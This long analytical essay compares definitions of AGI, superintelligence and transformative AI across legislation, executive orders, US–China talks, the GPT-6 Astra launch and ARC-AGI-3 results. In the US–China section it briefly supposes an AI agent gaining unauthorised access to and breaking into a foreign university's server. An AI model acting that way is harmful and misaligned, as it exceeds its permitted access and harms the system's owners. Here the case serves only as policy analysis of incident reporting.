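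The bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems, and a developer that released one without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. It defines "advanced" separately from superintelligence, using a numerical threshold for the computation used in training. Superintelligence, which is defined more loosely, matters only to the department's research, which would cover how likely it is to emerge and what the government could do about it, up to and including nationalisation.

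The Commission's AGI has to match people in *all* cognitive domains, whereas the senators' superintelligence has to match them in only *most*. This departs from the usual order, in which superintelligence comes after AGI. An autonomous AI that could rewrite itself and matched people in 70% of domains would be a superintelligence under the bill but not AGI under the Commission's definition. Anyone who reads official American texts as a series of milestones could therefore put the two in the wrong order.

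### Why fines need a test that companies can apply in advance

A company can obey a rule only if it can tell, before it acts, whether the rule applies to it. American courts treat this clarity as a constitutional requirement, at least for criminal laws. In 1926, the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that punished state contractors for paying less than the "current rate" of wages in the locality. Employers paid a range of rates, and nobody could say where a locality ended, so a contractor had to guess whether he was committing a crime.

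A law that fined companies for building AGI without a licence would put them in much the same position. A developer that starts training a model in January can't know how its abilities will compare with people's by August, and users often discover new abilities after release. Even after training, the developer would have to choose between the Commission's definition, OpenAI's and a dozen others. The developer does know how many chips it has and how long it plans to run them, which is why several laws use training computation as their trigger.

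California's lawmakers spelled out this reasoning in their Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. It covers developers of "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts the heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Violations can bring fines of up to $1 million each. The act also requires a state department to review these definitions every year and to prefer ones that are simple, that developers can apply early, and that outsiders can verify. None of the AGI definitions covered so far meets all three criteria. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also applies to large frontier developers and backs its duties with fines.

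The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", a term that sounds like AGI but requires much less capability. A model qualifies if it displays "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", even if it is worse than a person at all of them. Today's chatbots run on such models. Although the definition is vague, providers' legal duties depend on it, and the European Commission can fine providers that breach them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

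The EU made the vagueness tolerable with computation thresholds and official designations. The Commission's 2025 guidelines give a rough computation figure for deciding which models count as general-purpose. The act sets a higher figure, above which a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" and its provider has extra duties. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. A provider may not be able to predict a designation, but it will know when it has received one. In principle, a legislature could treat AGI the same way, by having a regulator announce which systems qualify and starting the duties from that day. It would then need a regulator that companies trusted to decide. OpenAI and Microsoft had to improvise an expert panel for that role.

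Courts routinely hold people liable under vague standards. Americans have gone to prison for "restraint of trade", and drivers pay damages for failing to take "reasonable care". These standards work because judges have applied them to thousands of cases, so a lawyer can tell a client roughly what they allow. No court has ruled on whether a system was AGI. Courts could develop a legal meaning over time, but the first few defendants would learn what it was only when their own cases were decided.

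A study committee has none of these problems. At worst, a poor definition would probably make its report less useful. The committee can revise the definition at its next meeting, and working out a better one may be part of its job.

### Exceptions in both directions

The clearest counterexample to this pattern is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill would outlaw any system that meets either of its two definitions of artificial superintelligence: AI that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or AI that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reported that violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

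The first definition is close to the one in OpenAI's charter, with "domains or tasks" in place of "economically valuable work", so pursuing OpenAI's founding goal could become a crime if the bill became law. The word "most" is as unclear here as it is in the charter. The second definition is even harder to apply, because nobody can test whether a system could disempower humanity. A prosecutor would have to infer it from other evidence. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* raises a related enforcement problem, which is that regulators would have to decide when improvement across a broad enough range of abilities becomes unacceptable.

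Sanders and Casar gave the rest of the bill a measurable trigger. It would pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. After that, as Stan explains, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. A company would almost certainly reach the computation threshold long before it built a superintelligence, so it would usually be dealing with the department before the ban became relevant. This makes the vague definition less risky for companies than it looks, though a court might still find it too vague to support a prison sentence.

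The bill has not become law. Sanders plans to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January. The Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, but the bill still might not pass, let alone survive a presidential veto.

A different kind of trigger may also reach the new Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, which would add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop further AI with hardly any human work. That boundary is vague, but a company can observe how its own staff build models much more easily than it can compare a model with humanity. Trahan's choice suggests that lawmakers who worry about very advanced AI have options besides counting operations and defining AGI.

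The International AI Safety Report 2026 is an exception of the opposite kind. This review of the scientific evidence, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by some thirty governments, creates no duties, so it could have used AGI as freely as the US–China Commission did, but its subject is general-purpose AI. The 2025 edition had already warned readers not to confuse the two terms, and described AGI as a potential future AI that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. The 2026 edition considers whether progress up to 2030 will slow, continue or accelerate, and those scenarios don't require a date for AGI. I suspect a panel with members from so many countries chose this approach because it wanted findings that readers can check against existing systems and needed to avoid a dispute over terminology.

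These exceptions narrow the pattern. Lawmakers who want to fine companies have mostly given them a measurable criterion or a regulator's decision to go by. Lawmakers who only ask for advice sometimes name AGI.

### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in their documents wherever the law allowed (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The order gave superintelligence an official American meaning unrelated to any milestone. An order he had signed less than four months earlier still used the older term in its title, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026).

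Donald Trump's order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, praises frontier systems that go far beyond what earlier researchers imagined, but it defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever a 2020 law already called artificial intelligence. CounselStack's copy of that law, *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives set by people. This includes spam filters, so under the federal government's definition, superintelligence has existed for decades.

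Trump doesn't use the term consistently. On the day he signed the order, he told his guests that "whoever wins super intelligence wins", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. He presumably meant some future or much more powerful technology, since countries or companies wouldn't still be competing to win something that every email provider already has.

The order has little legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that it changes no statute, imposes nothing on private companies and has no penalties. But its request for a new definition could matter. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose wording for Congress that reflected the abilities of frontier systems. A narrow definition written for those systems might exclude the spam filter. If Congress then replaced "artificial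 intelligence" with it throughout federal law, some statutes could stop covering ordinary AI. The order didn't require the adviser to publish his proposal, and the White House doesn't appear to have released one by early December.

Trump has promoted the name more forcefully than the order does. On 8 October, he posted that the White House considers anyone who still uses the old term "THE ENEMY". In late November, he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what public companies tell investors, would soon make "super intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that a binding rule would probably need a cost-benefit analysis and could be challenged on free-speech grounds. Under such a rule, a company that sells film recommendations might have to say that it sells super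 intelligence, so investors could not tell from the term whether the company had built anything like the systems Sanders wants to ban.

On the same day as the order, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry
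- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the others' reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

The accord's title mentions super intelligence, but its recommendation is for "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", as Arnold & Porter quote it. Companies can start on all four layers without asking whether any model is superintelligent, but they do have to decide how strict the checks should be. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method, so two companies could both claim to comply after very different audits.

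Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* found no penalties in it. Arnold & Porter list several ways it could still acquire some legal force: regulators could treat a broken promise as a deceptive practice, customers could copy the four layers into their contracts, and courts could come to see them as what a reasonable company does. The accord also leaves room for later legislation. In any of these cases, lawyers would argue about the quality of a company's controls and audits, and perhaps about which models are "frontier", but hardly at all about the word in the title.

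### One channel, two names

Trump's preferred term was already in diplomatic use a few days before the order. When he and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September, they agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The US government calls the talks the "U.S.–China Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement of 26 September called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

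The two governments also gave different accounts of the name. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for the emerging technologies the agreement covers. Trump added that Xi seemed to like the term. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the ministry's reply that China "respects the US side's wording".

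China kept using its own name for the dialogue. Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that two days later its spokesman Guo Jiakun referred to the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that he had used almost the same phrase in May, after an earlier summit in Beijing, so the Chinese name was the older one.

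The US and China have continued preparing for talks despite this difference. In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US had begun "a new dialogue with China on SI", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reported that he hoped to advance the dialogue when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November.

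This is only modest evidence that governments can cooperate while disagreeing about what superintelligence is, because they may not disagree. Under Trump's order, "Super Intelligence" and "artificial intelligence" cover the same systems, so the two names may refer to the same subject. A conflict would arise if Washington limited SI to frontier systems and Beijing wanted to discuss, say, AI and youth employment.

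Above all, the two governments need to define "serious incident". Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its own AI companies report such incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the talks to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

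Those two triggers would often lead to different decisions. Suppose an American company's agent broke into a Chinese university's server, copied a few files and damaged nothing. Washington would have to warn Beijing under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's. Officials have to settle which trigger applies before the first such call, whatever name they use for the technology.

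## Whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI under each definition

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. By the end of that weekend, OpenAI's president and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia had both said that AGI was here. Astra is a useful test of the definitions because supporters and critics of that claim were judging the same system at about the same time.

### What Brockman and Huang said

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at a briefing that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He expected people looking back in a few years to date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added that "it might be about this model", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying, "For me personally,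 I do think we're there."

Journalists differed in how strongly they reported these remarks as a claim that Astra was AGI. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reported that Brockman had told reporters Astra qualified as AGI, but also quoted him leaving readers to decide for themselves. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported only that people could eventually see Astra as the arrival of AGI. Gizmodo described OpenAI as "not quite declaring AGI".

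OpenAI does not seem to have formally declared AGI. The best evidence is Brockman's answer when asked at the briefing, where he gave a personal opinion but declined to make it official. According to an account in The New Stack, quoted by Siegler in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, since the Microsoft clause had lapsed in April, and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he recalled that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and said that "it hasn't played out like that at all".

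Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was less guarded, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and congratulating OpenAI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) pointed out that the rest of his post was about the Nvidia chips OpenAI had used to train Astra and the 400,000 more on their way.

Huang didn't define AGI in the post, but in March he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it meant the ability to create a $1 billion company, and that it had been achieved. If that was true, Astra can't have been the first AGI. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) counts two declarations by Huang before September.

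### The two ARC-AGI-3 scores

Brockman's strongest evidence was Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because of the "harness", the software that shows the model each game state and passes its moves back.

A language model retains nothing between requests, so the software must resend anything the model needs from earlier ones. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could carry forward notes it wrote, but it lost the reasoning behind its last move. The Provider Adapter harness preserves that reasoning, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and condenses older material when the record gets long. ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six reasoning-effort settings.

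| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's score varied greatly with the effort setting under the Standard harness, but hardly at all with the adapter. Astra apparently missed points mostly because it kept losing track of its reasoning, rather than because the games were too hard for it.

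OpenAI had complained about this before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026), published in July, argued that the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did far better when it could retain its reasoning. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores used one standard set-up to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes both a standard score, which compares models from different companies under the same conditions, and a score that shows how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it.

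Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which Sol had used, Astra scored 62.7%, still an enormous improvement. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explained the mistake and admitted that the site's own launch coverage had made it too.

Astra's 99.9% score is weaker evidence for AGI than it looks, because good software can raise an older model's score just as high. TechRepublic reported that Nvidia had already reached 100% by adding memory and tools to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored roughly 30% without them. If the two runs used comparable games, anyone who considers Astra AGI because of its score should also consider Nvidia's system AGI.

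ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this presumably means that at least one person solved each game, since TechRepublic gives the average tester's score as 48%. At its highest setting, Astra beat that average with either harness. ARC Prize also tested about 500 members of the public to measure how many actions people need. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That median is a fairly demanding standard because it covers only people who finished the level.

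ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call Astra AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games cover only a small part of that, because they have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside a game. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

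### Astra against the definitions

On 10 September the AGI Society, which supports research on general intelligence, published a comparison of Astra with tests that researchers have proposed. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The table below provides definitions.

| Definition | Verdict | Evidence |
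| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's charter: better than humans at most economically valuable work | Not measured | OpenAI published no GDPval result at the launch |
| Levels of AGI: Emerging | Met | The chatbots of 2023 already qualified |
| Levels of AGI: Competent or higher | Not measured | The broad benchmark that the levels need doesn't exist |
| Ten-domain AGI score of 100% | Not measured | The definition's website had scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026 |
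| Chollet's learning efficiency | Not measured | Astra learned the games in few actions, but its training also counts as experience |
| Profit test: able to earn about $100 billion | Not measured | It would take a forecast of Astra's future profits |
| Profit test: has earned $100 billion | Not met | Astra had been on sale for only a few days |
| Growth test: 10% a year | Not met | Growth is nowhere near 10%, and investors don't expect it soon |

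Astra clearly meets only one of the tests, which ChatGPT had met three years earlier. No one has measured Astra against most of the others, so the evidence doesn't show whether it is AGI under those definitions.

The gap for the charter's definition is the most surprising, because OpenAI has its own benchmark of paid work, GDPval. TechRepublic noticed that it was missing from the launch materials. That doesn't show that Astra did badly, since OpenAI may have had an innocent reason for leaving it out. OpenAI did publish other results, which AGI Society collected: 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Converting these scores into a share of "economically valuable work" would require knowing how people do on the same tasks and how much employers pay for them.

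Astra's ten-domain score depends heavily on whether a grader would count its stored notes as long-term memory. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system stores memories in the model itself or in a "scratchpad" is a detail, as long as it learns from its user and adapts. He added that scratchpads had worked far better than almost anyone expected. Hendrycks and colleagues are warier of such aids, so a good result on a weeks-long test would help Brockman's case more than another perfect score on a puzzle set.

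Chollet's definition gives a mixed result. Astra needed about half as many actions per level as the human baseline, so it learned very efficiently once a game began. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar games its training included. Joscha Bach, an early adopter of the term AGI, objects to how much training current AI needs. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better. That standard is well above human level, but his complaint about training fits Chollet's formula.

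No model could pass the second profit test quickly. According to Roytburg, Nvidia's latest quarter was the most profitable in the history of capitalism, with revenue (not profit) of $96 billion. Huang's own test, creating a $1 billion company, is also unsettled. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, thought Astra could create one in theory, but called this "a hypothetical" until somebody sees one person with a model, or an AI agent alone, build a business that size.

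Any technology would fail a growth test a week after its launch, so it makes more sense to ask whether investors expect faster growth. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, looks at real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates, which rise when people expect to be much richer soon and so have less reason to save. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates, so an economy about to grow at 10% should have real rates near 10%. Rates had risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but he told Roytburg that Astra had added little. He also cited a paper by the MIT economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields have on average fallen slightly around major model releases. Investors may be wrong, and their behaviour is evidence about transformative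 AI in the economic sense but very little evidence about whether Astra could pass a memory test.

The AGI Society's comparison mostly agrees with the primary results. Its ARC-AGI-3 scores match ARC Prize's, although it doesn't mention that the figure of 96% of levels came from runs with the adapter. A bigger weakness is that it relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for two of the classic tests, including Turing's imitation game. The Society itself warns elsewhere against crediting Astra with other systems' abilities. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, but a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only formalised and checked it. The same caution should apply to evidence from older models, since a model trained for office work isn't necessarily better than its predecessors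 at passing for a person in conversation.

### Disagreements about Astra and about the word

Supporters' best argument is that Astra can do many kinds of work and handle new situations. Earlier AI agents mostly used other programs through connectors, which somebody had to write for each program. Some could also work through the screen, as people do, but Brockman told Stratechery that for him Astra had "crossed the threshold" in this skill. In principle, an agent that does this well can use any software that people can. OpenAI's examples, as Axios lists them, include laying out a circuit board, drafting a tax return and building a 3D city. Astra also helped improve a mathematical result on gaps between prime numbers. Since it can also work out unfamiliar games, it is hard to describe Astra as confined to one narrow field.

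Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* makes the case more formally, and has the advantage of using criteria the consultancy wrote down in August 2025. Forrester defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. At the first of its four stages, "competent AGI", a system has to work effectively only within a specific domain and under close supervision. Forrester concluded that Astra had barely reached this stage, but conceded that what Astra learns "dies with the run" and that collaboration was the weakest of its three abilities.

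Part of Forrester's evidence is wrong, or at least misleading. Forrester says Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's harness and wrote its own software libraries during play. According to ARC Prize, the 62.7% didn't come from the set-up in which Astra wrote those libraries, which was called PRO-LONG and gave it a place to run code. Forrester's point about tool-building still holds, because Astra did build the tools.

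Some critics disputed what Astra can do. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Anyone with access to the model can test this prediction. Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it lacked a creative spark and did only things he could do himself, but faster. Halperin complained that he had to "babysit" a model for three hours while it moved his playlists from iTunes to Spotify, but he was using GPT-5.6, so his experience isn't evidence about Astra.

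Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, called Astra "pretty impressive" and noted that several reports described it as a genuine advance, in a passage from his first reaction that gleem quotes in the Physics Forums discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*. He felt vindicated because Astra had worked out the games by building symbolic models of them, an approach he had recommended for years. His objection was to Huang, who he thought had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat".

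Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had a complete list of what Astra can and can't do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", meaning the first large language models. He and Goertzel could agree about every result in the table and still give opposite answers, because Agüera y Arcas requires only generality, while Goertzel also requires creativity. The Hornet, a business newsletter, divides AGI into four thresholds: reasoning, acting in the world, inner experience, and moral and social behaviour. It concludes that AI has met only the first, which puts us in the "AGI 1 era". Brockman could accept nearly all of that assessment and still say that we are in the AGI era.

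Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, went further and argued that nobody can judge whether Astra was AGI, because the term has no stable definition. She called this "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". She is right about the term on its own, but whether Astra meets a specific definition, such as the growth test or the ten-domain score, is a factual question, even if no one has checked yet.

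### Whether anyone moved the threshold

Forrester accuses critics of "moving the goalposts" from AGI towards superintelligence, citing Marcus as its main example. Marcus helped to write the ten-domain definition, which requires the abilities of a well-educated adult, but he answered Huang with a different standard. This was a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. The list includes writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few well-educated adults can do. Marcus and Brundage counted success at eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence of generality.

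The dates don't support the charge. Marcus and Brundage published their list at the end of 2024, as the terms of a bet about AI at the end of 2027, before the ten-domain definition and well before Astra. Critics can fairly accuse Marcus of having two standards and using the harder one, but he didn't invent it in response to Astra's success. Forrester's much easier standard also predates Astra, whose performance fell between that standard and Marcus's harder one.

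The charge is more convincing when applied to the field over a longer period. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* recalls that for decades researchers thought passing the Turing test was nearly impossible and would be a strong sign of AGI. In 2025, people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the AI as the human more often than not, and hardly anyone announced AGI. Dropping a test is reasonable if a machine passes it while plainly lacking something the test was supposed to detect, and GPT-4.5 had obvious gaps, such as its inability to keep learning. It is suspicious if critics drop the test before they have identified such a gap.

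ARC Prize has behaved well by this standard so far. It had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even when it could solve the games, and it reported prominently that Astra had proved this wrong. Its plans are more debatable. It is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement in its next benchmarks. Most people never produce a major innovation, and no human can rebuild their own mind, so an AI could fail such tests and still satisfy ARC Prize's definition of AGI.

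Companies are also accused of the opposite, lowering the threshold when they have something to sell. Musser thinks AI researchers used to raise the threshold after each advance so that machines would still fall short, and that the leading companies are now trying to get rid of it. Gizmodo pointed out that Sam Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" earlier in 2026, when competitors were ahead, and suggested that OpenAI found the term useful again once it had a model to promote. Gizmodo's suggestion is a guess about motives, and Altman hasn't really reversed himself, since he also recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age.

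There is little sign that OpenAI rewrote its definition so that Astra would qualify. The charter's wording is demanding, and it was still on the company's website in June. Brockman didn't apply it, just as Huang didn't mention his $1 billion company in September. Their claims are hard to refute because neither stated a threshold Astra had to meet. OpenAI could make its claim easier to test by publishing Astra's results on GDPval and explaining what score would amount to "most economically valuable work".

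## How a loosely defined term can help different groups work together

Checking a claim like Brockman's requires a threshold for AGI, but cooperating may not. Engineers, economists and officials could work on the same subject and exchange results while each group kept its own definition. The best-known account of how this can work comes from a study of a zoology museum.

### The Berkeley museum

Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, examined the first three decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley. Annie Alexander, an amateur naturalist, founded the museum in 1908 and chose the zoologist Joseph Grinnell as its first director. Alexander and Grinnell depended on people who wanted quite different things from the museum.

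| Who | What they wanted | What they contributed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alexander | A record of California's wildlife before it disappeared | Money, daily supervision and over 20,000 specimens |
| Grinnell | Data for a theory of how changing environments drive evolution | Scientific direction and strict rules for collecting |
| Amateur collectors | A part in serious science, support for conservation, and time outdoors | Specimens and field notes |
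| Trappers | Mostly money | Animals that were rare or hard to catch |
| University administrators | Prestige and funding | A place on campus |

Many of them shared the goal of preserving California's nature, and the others cooperated for money. Paying them didn't always yield good specimens. Alexander complained that it was almost impossible to persuade a trapper to kill an animal without hitting it on the head, which broke the skull.

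Grinnell standardised how people collected animals, but he didn't try to make everyone agree about evolution or collect for the same reasons. Collectors had to record details such as the habitat and time of capture in a notebook with a set format. The rules were simple enough for someone who knew no biological theory to follow, but strict enough for professionals to use the results.

One day in March 1911, for example, Alexander's companion Louise Kellogg set 21 traps in the grass and caught two voles. For an amateur like her, preserving the animals could be an end in itself, but for Grinnell it was only the first step. His team needed labelled specimens to list the species found in each place and map where each species' range ended. They then compared these maps with maps of conditions such as temperature and rainfall. If a species' range stopped where the rainfall changed, rainfall might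 be what limited it.

Star and Griesemer call things like the specimens, notes and maps "boundary objects", and they distinguish four types:

- Repositories, such as the museum's indexed collection, let each group take what it needs.
- Ideal types, such as the idea of a species, describe no single animal exactly but are good enough for everyone to use.
- Coincident boundaries have the same outline but different contents. Collectors' maps of California showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps had the same borders but showed ecological zones.
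- Standardised forms, such as the field notebook, carry the same kind of information from one group to another.

Of the four types of boundary object, AGI is most like an ideal type. But the museum had all four, and they supported each other. A collector and a biologist with different ideas of a species could examine the same labelled skin. People who disagree about AGI have much less to examine together, although they share some tests, such as ARC-AGI-3.

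The museum is a single case, and Star and Griesemer present their discussion as suggestive rather than conclusive. They had much better records for Grinnell and Alexander than for the collectors and trappers. A simpler explanation for the cooperation is that Alexander, the museum's rich patron, paid the salaries, approved the expeditions, and hired and fired the staff. Her money must have mattered a great deal, but it couldn't by itself have turned an amateur's catch into ecological data, so the standard methods probably mattered too.

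### Why flexibility is not enough

The term "boundary object" became popular, and Star came to think that people were using it too loosely. *This is Not a Boundary Object* (Star, 2010) explains that the original idea had three components. The first was interpretive flexibility, the capacity to mean different things to different groups. The second was how the groups' work and information needs were organised. The third was movement between a loose version of the object and versions tailored to particular uses. Much of the later literature had concentrated on flexibility alone. By that standard, "success" and "justice" would be boundary objects just because people disagree about what they mean.

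*The Boundaries of Boundary Objects*, a university guide to Star's article, treats the third component, groups' ability to "tack back and forth" between the general and the specific, as a defining feature. Grinnell moved between the two when he turned the broad aim of preserving California into exact instructions for labels, then used the resulting collection to develop his theories.

Star also wrote, in a passage Moore quotes, that administrators and regulators often interfere with this movement by trying to make the loose and precise versions equivalent. OpenAI and Microsoft did something similar when they put the charter's broad description of AGI into a contract.

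The historian Peter Galison used a related idea, the "trading zone", to describe how physicists worked with engineers on projects such as radar. Traders from different cultures can agree on an exchange even if they value the goods for different reasons, and they often develop a simplified common language to do so. The radar teams' common language included "equivalent circuits", which physicists understood through field theory and engineers through their experience with radios. Traders have to work out their exchange together, whereas groups that share a boundary object can do most of their work separately.

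AI researchers and economists may be developing a language of this kind. One example is "the share of tasks that AI can do," which AI researchers can try to estimate from tests and economists can put into a model of growth, as Jones and colleagues did with cognitive work.

Sharing a loosely defined word doesn't always help groups work together. Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023), in *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, reviewed 161 papers on human–computer interaction published over 32 years. Some researchers used "agency" for the split-second feeling of having caused an event. Others used "agency" or "autonomy" for a person's ability to live independently or by their own values. Few researchers defined their terms, and most rarely built on work from outside their own area. Researchers in digital fabrication, connected devices and accessible technology had all studied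 how much people should delegate to machines or to other people, and they could probably have learned from each other. Bennett and colleagues concluded that the two words were vague "umbrella" terms and not yet effective boundary objects.

These accounts suggest three conditions that a loose term has to meet if it is to help groups work together:

1. The groups recognise a common subject in it, even if they describe that subject differently.
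2. They do joint work in which each group needs something from the others.
3. People move between the loose version and precise local versions, so that one group's results are useful to another.

### Transformative AI

TAI meets the first condition fairly well. Nearly everyone who uses the term means AI that changes society on a very large scale, whatever form the AI takes. The main weakness is that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also used the term for a change on the scale of electricity.

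The clearest joint project is *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal. It sets out nine "grand challenges", including growth, innovation, the distribution of income, safety risks and human well-being. Each would need different data and methods, so a shared subject is useful even if researchers use different models.

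Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal also give TAI a local definition, as AI that makes total factor productivity grow at least three to five times as fast as its historical average and keeps it growing at that rate. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

This definition is much less demanding than Cotra's. Suppose productivity has historically grown by 1% a year, so that the new rate is 3–5%. In a standard growth model in which capital receives a third of income, output per worker eventually grows at

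productivity growth / (1 − 1/3)

which is 4.5–7.5% a year. That would be extraordinary by modern standards, but nowhere near the 20–30% growth in Cotra's definition. Someone could therefore follow the agenda for years without studying a world that Cotra would call transformed. Because the agenda includes a number, a reader can discover this with a line of arithmetic.

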